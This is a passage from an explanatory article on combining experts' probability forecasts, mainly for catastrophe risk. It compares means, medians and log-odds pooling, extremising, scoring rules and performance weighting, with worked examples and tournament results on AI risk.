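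Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on why the number is extreme. Neyman imagines a monster hiding under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, sees nothing, and gives that bed 0.04% and the others 49.98% each. A second expert does the same with the second bed. Together, their observations nearly prove that the monster is under the third. The logarithmic pool gives the third bed 94.6%, while the linear pool leaves it at 49.98%. The low numbers in this example are based on evidence. Mennen (2021), in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, instead considers an unreliable source whose number is extreme for no good reason. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so such a source can move their average arbitrarily far in either direction, but it can barely move the average of a large panel's probabilities.

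Neyman and Roughgarden connect the two pools to two ways of scoring forecasts. Suppose an event happens that one forecaster had put at 1% and another at 0.1%. The quadratic score penalises them by the squared distance between their forecast and 1, giving nearly equal penalties of 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score penalises them by the negative natural logarithm of their forecast, giving 4.6 and 6.9. Now suppose someone is paid by one of these scores and pays the experts by the same score. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that this person maximises their worst-case profit by using the linear pool if the score is quadratic and the logarithmic pool if it is logarithmic. An analyst who thinks 1% and 0.1% are practically the same forecast therefore has some reason to average probabilities, and one who thinks they are very different has some reason to average log-odds.

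### Answers of 0% and 100%

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds together, so a single answer of 0%, which has odds of zero, makes the result zero whatever the other experts said. An answer of 100% has infinite odds and forces the pooled probability to 100% in the same way. If one expert says 0% and another says 100%, the result is undefined. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) avoids these problems by defining geometric pooling only for people who give every possibility a probability above zero.

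Real panels contain zeros, however, so the analyst has to replace them. Suppose Expert 4 had answered 0% and the analyst couldn't ask what this meant.

| Treatment of Expert 4's zero | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Replace it with 1% | 5.9% |
| Replace it with 0.1% | 3.4% |
| Replace it with 0.001% | 1.1% |
| Leave Expert 4 out | 10.3% |

The highest of these results is over nine times the lowest, and the analyst chooses which one to report without input from the experts. The arithmetic mean with the zero included is 15.35%, compared with 15.36% for the original answers, and the median is still 5.5%.

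The 0.1% in the table comes from *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience* (Allard, Comunian and Renard, 2012), which suggests keeping all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999. Its inputs were data such as well samples and seismic surveys, where a limit of one in a thousand may do little harm. On a question about extinction, the limit can replace probabilities that experts actually meant. Expert 4's original 0.05% is below the limit, so the rule would raise it to 0.1% and the pooled estimate from 2.9% to 3.4%. Applying the limit only to exact zeros is worse, because it would raise an answer of "impossible" to 0.1%, twice as high as an unchanged answer of 0.05%.

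### Updating on shared evidence

Statisticians have also compared the formulas by their general properties. One property concerns evidence that all the experts receive. Suppose all four experts learn that an important safeguard has failed a test, and agree that such a failure is three times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Bayes' rule then triples each expert's odds of catastrophe. The analyst can pool the experts' updated probabilities, or pool their original probabilities and update the result.

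With the geometric mean of odds the order makes no difference. For two experts with odds a and b,

√(3a × 3b) = 3 × √(a × b)

and the same holds for any number of experts. In the example both routes lead from 2.9% to 8.2%. With the arithmetic mean they come apart. Updating the mean of 15.4% gives 35.3%, but the experts' own updated answers are 75.3%, 24.2%, 4.1% and 0.15%, with a mean of 25.9%.

The gap arises because updating the pooled figure in effect raises Expert 1's weight from 25% to 38%, while letting each expert update separately keeps all the weights at 25%. Expert 1 gains weight for having thought the failure more likely before the test. Expert 1 gave it about twice the probability that Expert 4 did, because Expert 1 thought the catastrophe much more likely. Someone who regards the panel as a set of rival theories, one of which is right, may well think the reweighting is correct.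 On that view, the mistake is to average the updated answers with the old weights.

The property is called external Bayesianity because the group looks from outside like one person who follows Bayes' rule. Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, proved that under certain technical conditions only the logarithmic pool has it. Dietrich and List don't find those conditions especially compelling, and point out that some variants, in which the weights depend on the opinions, also have the property. They add that the property is desirable in practice because, without it, someone who controls when news comes out can influence the group's estimate. In the example, a person who wanted a high estimate could raise it by more than nine percentage points by holding back the test result until the analyst had averaged the answers.

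This assumes that the experts agree on how strong the evidence is. If two people disagree about AI, one may read a failed test as a dire warning and the other may read the same test as a routine bug. They then multiply their odds by different factors, and the property doesn't apply.

### Adding up sub-cases

The linear pool has a different advantage. Suppose a catastrophe can result from loss of control of AI or from misuse, but not both, and two experts divide the risk differently between the two.

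| | Loss of control | Misuse | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 8% | 2% | 10% |
| Another expert | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.5% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 2.8% | 7.1% |

Taking the arithmetic mean of the experts' probabilities for each sub-case and adding the results gives 7.5%, the same as taking the arithmetic mean of their totals. With the geometric mean of odds, pooling each sub-case and adding the resulting probabilities gives 5.7%, but pooling the totals gives 7.1%.

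Mennen thinks the geometric mean of odds is disqualified because its probabilities can fail to add up to 100% when exactly one of several events must happen. In Mennen's example there are three such events, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The geometric mean of odds is 32.5% for each event, for a total of 97.5%. The median does much worse, at 25% for each event and a total of 75%.

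In reply, *A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox* (Sevilla, 2021) attributed the problem to the analyst lumping two of the events together as "not A" before pooling. The logarithmic pool has a version for several outcomes, which takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Applied to all three events at once, it gives each of them one third, as it should. But the estimate for an event then depends on which other events the experts are asked about. The estimate for A is 32.5% if they are asked only about A, and 33.3% if they are asked about B and C as well.

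The effect can be larger for a risk estimate. The version for several outcomes gives 5.8% for the catastrophe in the table, but 7.1% if the analyst merges the two routes first. Dividing the catastrophe into more sub-cases never raises the logarithmic pool of the total, and lowers it whenever the experts disagree about the split. Dividing "no catastrophe" more finely can only raise it. An analyst who uses this pool should therefore fix the list of outcomes before seeing any answers.

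McConway proved in 1981 that with three or more outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that gives the same answer whether one pools before or after adding up the probabilities of sub-cases. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (Kyburg and Pittarelli, 2013) questions whether this property is desirable, using the example of a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. The first gives New Jersey a probability of 85%. The second gives it 90%, but is also certain that Nixon is an extraterrestrial. A rule that uses only the totals for each state can't take that belief into account, though it surely bears on how far to trust the second professor.

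### Why no rule has every property

These two properties conflict. Only under the linear pool does pooling the experts' probabilities for a whole event give the same answer as pooling them for each sub-case and adding the results. But unless one expert has all the weight, the linear pool's answer depends on whether the experts update on shared evidence before or after pooling. In a separate paper, Genest likewise found that only a rule that copies one person meets two appealing requirements.

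Dietrich and List set out a closely related conflict. Three requirements all sound reasonable:

- If all experts hold the same opinions, the pooled opinion is the same too.
- The pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event.
- Shared evidence has the same effect before and after pooling.

With more than two outcomes, the linear pool is the only rule that meets the first two requirements, and it fails the third unless it gives one expert all the weight. The logarithmic pool meets the first and third but fails the second. The second requirement prevents another kind of manipulation, in which a committee's chair changes the pooled probability of snow by adding a question about hail. Dietrich and List conclude that the linear pool can be justified as a fair procedure for representing a group's opinions, but not as a way to make the best use of the experts'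 evidence.

Analysts might also hope that a rule would preserve independence. If every expert thinks that two events are independent, they should presumably be independent under the pooled probabilities too. Kyburg and Pittarelli show how averaging can fail to do this, using a coin whose chance of heads a single person places somewhere between 10% and 50%. The arithmetic is the same for two experts, one at each end of that range. If both regard successive tosses as independent, they put the chance of two heads in a row at 1% and 25%. The averages are 30% for heads on one toss and 13% for two heads, but independent tosses would give 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. The logarithmic pool over the four possible sequences does keep the tosses independent here, giving 25% for one head and 6.25% for two. However, Dietrich and List note that neither pool preserves independence in every case unless it copies a single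 expert. Allard and colleagues agree with the classic review of the field, Genest and Zidek's *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), that it is unreasonable to require a pooling rule to preserve independence.

### Extremising

The requirement that the pool match a unanimous panel can also fail. In Neyman's example, two experts forecast tomorrow's toss of a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Before seeing any tosses, both would say 50%. Each then sees one toss land heads and moves to two-thirds.

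If both experts saw the same toss, they share one piece of evidence, and the pooled probability should be two-thirds. If they saw different tosses, the group knows of two heads, and the pooled probability should be three-quarters. Each expert reports two-thirds in both cases, and every rule described so far averages the reports, so it returns two-thirds either way.

Extremising corrects for this by moving the pooled estimate further from the point where the experts started. With s for the starting odds, g for the geometric mean of the experts' odds and d for the strength of the push, the formula is

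extremised odds = s × (g / s)^d

Setting d = 1 changes nothing. If d equals the number of experts, the formula adds up their evidence instead of averaging it, which is correct if their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome. Dietrich and List call a closely related rule multiplicative pooling and recommend it when the experts share some background information but the rest of their evidence is private.

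For the coin, s is 1 and g is 2. A probability of three-quarters is odds of 3, so the right value of d is 1.58. Full addition, with d = 2, would give odds of 4, or 80%, which is too high. Both tosses are evidence about the same unknown bias, so the second head is less informative than the first, even though different people saw them.

The result depends heavily on the starting point. Mennen considers two experts who both say 25% on the basis of independent evidence. If they started from 50%, each has found evidence against the event, and together they should say 10%. If they started from 10%, each has found evidence for it, and together they should say 50%. In the four-expert example the effect is even larger:

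| Strength of the push (d) | Start at 50% | Start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extremising) | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 8.0% |
| 4 (all evidence independent) | 0.00008% | 43% |

Many forecasters extremise from 50%, often without saying so, because with s = 1 the formula just raises the pooled odds to a power. This seems reasonable for a question that could easily go either way. It is hard to defend for a catastrophe that has never happened, because it treats a pooled answer of 2.9% as strong evidence of safety, even though an expert who started from 1% would have become more worried to reach 2.9%. But it is also hard to say what starting point the four experts shared, or whether they shared one at all.

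Extremising the arithmetic mean on the probability scale can produce impossible results. Doubling the mean's distance from 50% changes the example's 15.4% to −19%.

Neyman cites work by Ville Satopää and colleagues in which a push of strength 2 did well on real forecasts. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) derives the strength that does best if an adversary arranges who knows what. For large panels, it is about 1.73, the square root of 3. This result concerns estimates of quantities, so using it for log-odds is an extrapolation. The result also requires, roughly, that each additional expert's information adds less than the previous one's, a condition that can fail badly. Suppose that two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and are asked whether the coins match. Both say 50%, although together they know the answer. No formula that uses only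 their two numbers and the starting estimate can recover it.

How far to extremise a panel's combined probability depends on how much evidence its members share. Experts who have read the same papers and argued with one another for years probably share most of their evidence and disagree mainly because they interpret it differently, so d should be close to 1. The same applies when members exchange what they know before giving their final answers, because each answer then already includes the others' evidence, and extremising would count it again.

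## Choosing between the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds

For the four experts, the arithmetic mean is 15.4%, the median is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.9%. No rule has every attractive property, so the choice depends on how the experts arrived at their numbers and how well each rule has done on questions that have since been resolved.

### What averaging log-odds assumes

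The geometric mean of odds averages the experts' log-odds, which measure the strength of their evidence. An answer of 50% has log-odds of zero, so it counts as no evidence either way, which is useful when people write 50% because they have no idea. If four experts say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the arithmetic mean is 10.8% and the geometric mean of odds is 2.5%. Giving the 50% so little influence is a drawback if the fifth expert has good reasons for it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives a similar example for an AI forecasting system in which a failed run counts as an answer of 50%. If one run in five fails and the others say 95%, the arithmetic mean drops by about nine percentage points and the geometric mean of odds by about four.

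Averaging log-odds also suits experts who share the same evidence but misjudge its strength. Suppose the right probability is 1%, but one expert's odds are three times too high and another's are three times too low, so they report 2.9% and 0.34%. The two errors cancel in the geometric mean of odds, which gives 1%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities is 1.6%.

The argument for the geometric mean of odds is weaker if the experts have different evidence. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each rule gives exactly the right probability. For two experts, the geometric mean of odds is exact if both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies. If instead both judge their evidence correctly, and their pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the geometric mean of odds is too cautious, and the analyst should add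 up the evidence, as in full extremising. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) lists independence and good calibration (events that a person puts at 20% happen 20% of the time) as the assumptions people have made when advocating the geometric mean of odds, but by Tammet and colleagues' derivation, those assumptions support adding up the evidence instead.

### Scores on resolved questions

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, a version of the quadratic score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

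Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, compared ways of combining forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than either the arithmetic mean or the median. Extremising it, which means moving the combined probability further from 50%, improved the score again, but Satopää and colleagues chose how far to move it after seeing the outcomes.

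Jaime Sevilla, who recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default, relied mainly on this result in 2021. A forum user who writes as Simon_M then tested the rules on 847 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. The typical question had 78 forecasters. Simon_M computed each rule once with equal weights and once with more weight on recent forecasts:

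| | Brier score, equal weights | Log score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more | Log score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 | 0.380 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 | 0.392 |

The geometric mean of odds ranks first in every column, but it beats the arithmetic mean by only 5–7%. Giving recent forecasts more weight made about twice as much difference to the Brier score as changing the formula. With that weighting, even the arithmetic mean beats an equally weighted geometric mean of odds.

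Newer tests on AI forecasters don't clearly favor either the arithmetic mean or the geometric mean of odds. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the pooled forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models with those of a stronger single model. Each comparison group had more than 1,000 questions, half of them for testing. The arithmetic mean matched or beat the stronger model's Brier score for 70 pairs, and the geometric mean of odds did so for 52. But the geometric mean of odds came within 5% of the stronger model's score for 375 pairs, compared with 345 for the arithmetic mean.

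When Peng and colleagues fitted weights to the other half of the questions, the linear rule matched or beat the stronger model for 315 pairs, while the log-odds rule did so for only 84. The fitted weights didn't have to add up to one, so the linear rule could also scale every forecast down, which would help if the models overestimated the probability of most events. This makes the result hard to apply to a plain average of experts' probabilities.

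### Why the lead may not carry over to catastrophes

An average of many people's probabilities tends to be too close to 50%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that such averages match reality better after they are extremised, or moved towards 0 or 1. The geometric mean of odds is usually further from 50% than the arithmetic mean, so it is already partly extremised. Mennen argued that this easily explains its better record, and that it might have no advantage once both means are extremised by the best amount.

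Sevilla checked this on the Metaculus questions by extremising both rules with strengths from 1 to 3, in steps of 0.05, and comparing the best version of each. Their Brier scores were identical, and the geometric mean of odds remained better only on the log score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. Mennen therefore seems to be mostly right about the Brier scores. The advantage on the log score may still matter for rare events, where that score is most sensitive, though Sevilla picked the strengths with hindsight.

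The best strength also changes over time. Simon_M reports that Metaculus forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% afterwards, on the site's own measure. Simon_M then tried setting the strength each time from the previous 100 questions. Over the most recent 200 or so questions, this method performed almost the same as the plain geometric mean of odds and the median.

Pushing a pooled estimate away from 50% lowers it if it is already below 50%. Metaculus users overestimated how often the events they were asked about would happen, so any rule that gave lower numbers had an advantage. The geometric mean of the probabilities, without rescaling, gives a lower estimate than the geometric mean of odds and had a slightly better Brier score (0.114 against 0.116, with recent forecasts weighted more). When Sevilla applied it to the probability of each event *not* happening, which raises the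 estimate, it did much worse. Experts on extinction might overestimate or underestimate the risk, and there is no record of outcomes to check them against.

These data sets also contain few forecasts in the very low range that matters for catastrophe risk. Simon_M's calculation covered probabilities from 1% to 99%. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) compares pooling rules using 44 superforecasters' forecasts of 123 events, 23 of which happened. It replaces answers of 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%. Neither source helps much with an answer as low as Expert 4's 0.05%.

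The choice of rule hardly matters when people roughly agree. Sevilla simulated 100,000 panels of ten forecasters and found that when the answers lay roughly between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds usually differed by at most three percentage points. With answers between 0.7% and 99.2%, the difference reached 18 points. The two rules did about equally well in a 1978 experiment by David Seaver with 11 groups of four people and 100 general-knowledge questions, but all the probabilities were between 5% and 95%. The difference can be modest even for a catastrophe if the estimates are close together. Luisa Rodriguez averaged four estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war (1.40%, 2.21%, 0.39% and 0.40%) and got 1.1%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 0.84%.

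The most useful evidence would come from resolved questions on which forecasters disagreed widely. A commenter asked Simon_M for that comparison, but the published scores cover all the questions together. Not many questions would be needed. Out of 100 with forecasts as spread out as those of the four experts, about 15 of the events should happen if the arithmetic mean is accurate, and about three if the geometric mean of odds is accurate.

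### When exactly one model is right

The arithmetic mean has a strong justification when the answers come from incompatible models and exactly one of them is right. The law of total probability then gives the answer. With two models, it is

P(catastrophe) = P(model 1) × P(catastrophe given model 1) + P(model 2) × P(catastrophe given model 2)

This is a weighted average, with each model's probability as its weight. If the models are equally likely, it is the ordinary average.

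In a common illustration, a fair coin decides whether a second coin lands heads 99% of the time or 1% of the time. The probability that the second coin lands heads is 0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 1% = 50%. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, which is incoherent because the two should sum to 100%. The geometric mean of the odds, 99 and 1/99, is 1, which corresponds to the correct probability of 50%. The example therefore counts against the geometric mean of probabilities but not the geometric mean of odds.

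The two rules give different answers for a less symmetrical bet. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability, and a player wins only if both land heads. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. The odds are 1/99 and 49/51, and their geometric mean is 0.0985, which is a probability of 9.0%. If a win pays $80 and a loss loses $20, the bet breaks even at 20%. A 25% chance of winning gives an average gain of $5 per play, while a 9.0% chance gives an average loss of about $11. Someone who played 1,000 times, with a new second coin each time, would win about 250 times and gain about $5,000, so the mean is right here.

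Log-odds averaging fails here because the 1% is a probability conditional on the second coin being bad, not evidence that the coin is bad.

The philosopher Toby Ord made a related objection in the comments on Sevilla's recommendation. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and another is worth 500 with a probability that one expert puts at 10% and a second at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is 5.05%, which makes the second option worth 25.25 on average, more than the certain 10. The geometric mean of odds gives 1.04%, which makes it worth only 5.2. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the geometric mean of odds makes even a prize of 500,000 worth only about 5.3. Ord finds this crazy, since one of the two experts sees a 10% chance of winning a huge prize.

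Another commenter replied that reasonably calibrated people would almost never disagree that much unless one of them had decisive information, such as having seen how a coin landed, and that in that case the tiny number should get a lot of weight. Ord answered that scientists often report such numbers. They build a model, calculate a probability of one in a trillion, and report that as the probability of the event, without allowing for the chance that the model is wrong.

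Sevilla accepted part of the objection. His revised advice is to average probabilities when experts reason from mutually exclusive assumptions, and to use the geometric mean of odds for all-things-considered estimates, which already allow for other people's views and for errors in the expert's own model. This division seems sensible, but real panels often fall between the two cases. Two experts may share most of their assumptions but disagree about one, or their estimates may allow for only some kinds of error. When a commenter pointed out that assumptions can be more or less exclusive, Sevilla suggested looking at how much the forecasters rely on different information.

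Choosing the wrong rule loses more accuracy when experts disagree widely. Tammet and colleagues measured this loss in bits, where a forecaster loses one bit by giving the actual outcome half the probability that the best possible forecast would have given it. In their simulation of two equally likely readings of a question, where the arithmetic mean is exact, using the geometric mean of odds lost only 0.002 bits per question. In their simulation of exaggerated log-odds, where the geometric mean of odds is exact, using the arithmetic mean lost 0.015 bits. But their simulated answers were mostly moderate. In the four-expert example, where the spread is wide, wrongly using the geometric mean of odds is the worse error. Reporting 2.9% when 15.4% is right loses 0.20 bits on average, and the opposite mistake loses 0.12.

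### How the choice of score determines a pool

Neyman and Roughgarden used a general method to match pools to proper scoring rules, which give people their best expected score when they report what they believe. The matching pool depends on each forecaster's stake, the difference between their reward if the event happens and their reward if it doesn't. Under the quadratic score, which penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome, a forecast of p has a stake of 2p − 1. Under the logarithmic score, the stake is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

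To pool the forecasts, the analyst averages the experts' stakes and finds the probability whose stake equals that average. Averaging 2p − 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and averaging log-odds gives the geometric mean of odds. The same construction gives other pools for the infinitely many other proper scoring rules.

The matching pool provides the largest guaranteed improvement over picking one expert at random and repeating that expert's number. For the four experts, the improvements are as follows, with negative numbers meaning that the pool does worse:

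| | Quadratic score, catastrophe happens | Quadratic score, no catastrophe | Log score, catastrophe happens | Log score, no catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.042 | 0.042 | 1.85 | 0.037 |
| Geometric mean of odds | −0.185 | 0.065 | 0.175 | 0.175 |

Under its own scoring rule, each pool improves on the experts' average score by the same amount in both outcomes, and no other estimate can guarantee more. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* proves the weaker result that the arithmetic mean never scores worse than the experts do on average, under either the quadratic or the logarithmic rule. The geometric mean of odds has no such guarantee under the quadratic rule, as the −0.185 in the table shows.

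This settles the choice for someone who has already chosen a score and wants the largest guaranteed gain. It doesn't determine which score to choose, or which pooled probability is closest to the truth. The guarantee depends only on the worse of the two outcomes, however unlikely that outcome is. On the log score, the arithmetic mean guarantees a gain of only 0.037, but it gains 1.85 if the catastrophe happens, ten times as much as the geometric mean of odds does. Someone who thought a catastrophe at all likely could reasonably prefer the arithmetic mean.

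Neyman advises analysts to choose both a pooling method and a scoring rule based on how much they think small probabilities differ from one another. He doesn't think they should simply pick the method that matches their scoring rule. In Simon_M's test, the geometric mean of odds did better under both scoring rules, including the one that matches the arithmetic mean.

### The case for the median

The median protects against typing errors, jokes and carelessly extreme forecasts without requiring the analyst to identify them. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) pooled the first thirty forecasts on each question in several seasons of a forecasting tournament. The median generally had a better Brier score than the mean, which the study attributes to outliers.

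The median's advantage over the mean disappears where outliers are rare. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares ways of pooling ten forecasts from one AI system. The median had a Brier score of 0.1138, and the mean and a trimmed mean did about equally well. Ten runs of one system are presumably less likely than ten people to include an extreme, careless answer.

The median's drawback is that it doesn't depend on how far the extreme answers are from the rest, even when a large minority gives them. If three experts say 1% and two say 60%, the median is 1%, although two fifths of the panel think a catastrophe is more likely than not. The median would also be 1% if those two said 2%.

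An extreme answer may be the best-informed one. One commenter on Sevilla's post imagined a high-ranking government official who gives an unusual new policy a 90% chance, when everyone else gives it 1%. With nine outsiders, the median is 1%, the geometric mean of odds is 2.0% and the arithmetic mean is 9.9%. If the official knows the policy is about to be announced, all three are far too low, so the analyst has to ask why the official disagrees.

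### Choosing a rule for a particular panel

Before choosing a formula, the analyst should ask each expert what their number allows for. "If your model of this danger is wrong, is that already in your estimate?" is more useful than asking how confident the expert feels. The analyst should also ask what evidence each expert has that the others lack, and get a reason for any answer that would change the pooled result a lot. The answers suggest different rules:

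| What the analyst learns | Rule | Four-expert example |
|---|---|---|
| Each number assumes one of several incompatible models, and exactly one is right | Arithmetic mean, weighted by each model's probability | 15.4% with equal weights |
| The numbers are all-things-considered estimates from mostly shared evidence | Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% |
| Some extreme numbers have no explanation, and the analyst can't check them | Median | 5.5% |
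| The panel consists of camps with incompatible models, and each camp's members differ only in judgement | Geometric mean of odds within each camp, then arithmetic mean across camps | 12.5% if Experts 1 and 2 form one camp and Experts 3 and 4 the other |

Sevilla uses the geometric mean of odds by default, but switches to the arithmetic mean when the probabilities rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. He would remove badly calibrated outliers, or use the median if he couldn't. He would extremise if the same group's past forecasts had been underconfident. Extinction forecasts have no such track record, so an analyst who extremises them has to base the size of the adjustment on forecasts about ordinary questions.

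The analyst should also convert every answer to the period that matters before pooling. Suppose one expert thinks an institution has a 10% chance of failing each year and another thinks 0.1%, with each year independent of the last. Over a century, the first expert's figure implies near-certain failure and the second's implies a 9.5% chance, so the arithmetic mean is 55%. Averaging the yearly figures first gives 5.05%, which becomes 99.4% over a century. That calculation is wrong if one of the experts is right, because every year the institution survives is evidence for the second expert. The order shifts the geometric mean of odds in the opposite direction, giving 98% if the analyst converts first and 65% if they pool first.

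One figure is enough if every rule that fits the panel leads to the same decision. In a simple model that Tammet and colleagues use, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of the loss exceeds the precaution's cost divided by the size of the loss. If a precaution costs 1% of the loss it would prevent, all the estimates in the table above support it. If it costs 10%, the arithmetic mean and the two-camp estimate support it, but the median and the geometric mean of odds don't. When the decision depends on the rule, the analyst should report the experts' answers, each rule's figure, and the assumption about those answers that leads to it.

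## Giving some experts more weight than others

Equal weights express a judgement too, namely that the analyst has no reason to trust one expert more than another. Often there is a reason: an expert may have a better forecasting record, or know the field better. Both pooling formulas can allow for this. If the weights w1 to wn add up to 1, the weighted arithmetic mean is

w1 × p1 + w2 × p2 + ... + wn × pn

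The weighted geometric mean of odds raises each expert's odds to the power of that expert's weight, multiplies the results together and converts the product back into a probability.

In the four-expert example, the analyst might give one expert two fifths of the weight and the other three a fifth each:

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 15.4% | 2.9% |
| Expert 1 counts double | 22.4% | 5.7% |
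| Expert 4 counts double | 12.3% | 1.3% |

Giving double weight to Expert 1 instead of Expert 4 almost doubles the arithmetic mean and more than quadruples the geometric mean of odds. An analyst who picked the weights after seeing the answers could get close to whatever estimate they wanted, so the weights should come from something the analyst measured beforehand.

### Weights from test questions

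The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way to measure experts' performance. It works with quantities, such as centimetres of sea-level rise, rather than the probability of a single event.

The analyst first collects perhaps ten or twenty test questions from the experts' own field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, then over many questions 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values should fall into the four intervals, from lowest to highest.

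The calibration score measures how far the expert's results depart from those shares. With N questions, expected shares p1 to p4 and observed shares s1 to s4, the analyst calculates

D = 2N × [s1 ln(s1 / p1) + s2 ln(s2 / p2) + s3 ln(s3 / p3) + s4 ln(s4 / p4)]

The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance. The analyst reads this probability from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

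Someone could earn a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score. For each question, the analyst sets a background range wide enough to contain everyone's answers, and works out the fractions r1 to r4 of it that the expert's four intervals cover. The information score is the average over all questions of

p1 ln(p1 / r1) + p2 ln(p2 / r2) + p3 ln(p3 / r3) + p4 ln(p4 / r4)

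An expert's information score rises as their ranges get narrower. The expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. Cooke's usual version also gives no weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff, which is set where the combined forecast scores best.

Suppose a cautious and a confident expert answer 20 test questions. The cautious one's ranges cover half of the background range and miss the truth 4 times, while the confident one's cover a tenth of it and miss 10 times. If everything is symmetrical around the medians, the scores are as follows:

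| | Cautious expert | Confident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.00014 |
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Product | 0.23 | 0.00024 |
| Weight | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The confident expert's information score is almost five times higher, but their calibration score is about 4,500 times lower. The method can therefore give almost all the weight to a few experts. In the four-expert example, dropping Expert 4 would raise the arithmetic mean from 15.4% to 20.5%.

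Bamber, Oppenheimer, Cooke and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a slow catastrophe in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*. At workshops in the United States and the United Kingdom, 22 experts answered test questions and then gave ranges for snow accumulation, surface runoff and ice discharge in Greenland and Antarctica. With 5°C of warming, the performance-weighted median forecast was 51 cm of sea-level rise from the ice sheets by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 178 cm. With 2°C, the median was 26 cm, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm.

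Bamber and colleagues report that performance weights generally produce better calibrated and more informative forecasts than equal weights do. They add that the method is good at finding experts who judge their own uncertainty well, who may not be those with the highest scientific reputation. But such a comparison makes performance weights look better than they are if the analyst scores the combined forecast on the same test questions used to set the weights.

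In *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), Abigail Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 earlier studies. When they used the same questions to set the weights and score the forecasts, performance weights did better in 32 of the studies. When they set the weights with 80% of the questions and scored the forecasts on the rest, performance weights still did better in 26. The score multiplies calibration by information, and on the held-back questions the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but somewhat less well calibrated. That is a good trade for many purposes, but a worse one for estimating catastrophe risk, because the danger lies at the extremes of the range and a narrower range is more likely to leave it out.

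Experts who estimate extinction risk can't be tested on past human extinctions, because there have been none. The closest substitute is their record of forecasts on smaller, shorter-range questions.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to build such a record. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and half were experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth they saw another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

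In a summary written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI. As in LEAP's questions, a catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
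| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

An analyst who wants one number from these two groups has to decide whether to give equal weight to each group or to each person. For catastrophe by 2100, the arithmetic mean of the two medians is 7.1% if the groups get equal weight and 4.6% if each person does. The second figure is lower because 88 superforecasters answered the question and only 30 AI experts did. Equal weights for the groups seem easier to defend, because the number of people the organisers recruited for each group is not evidence about which group is right.

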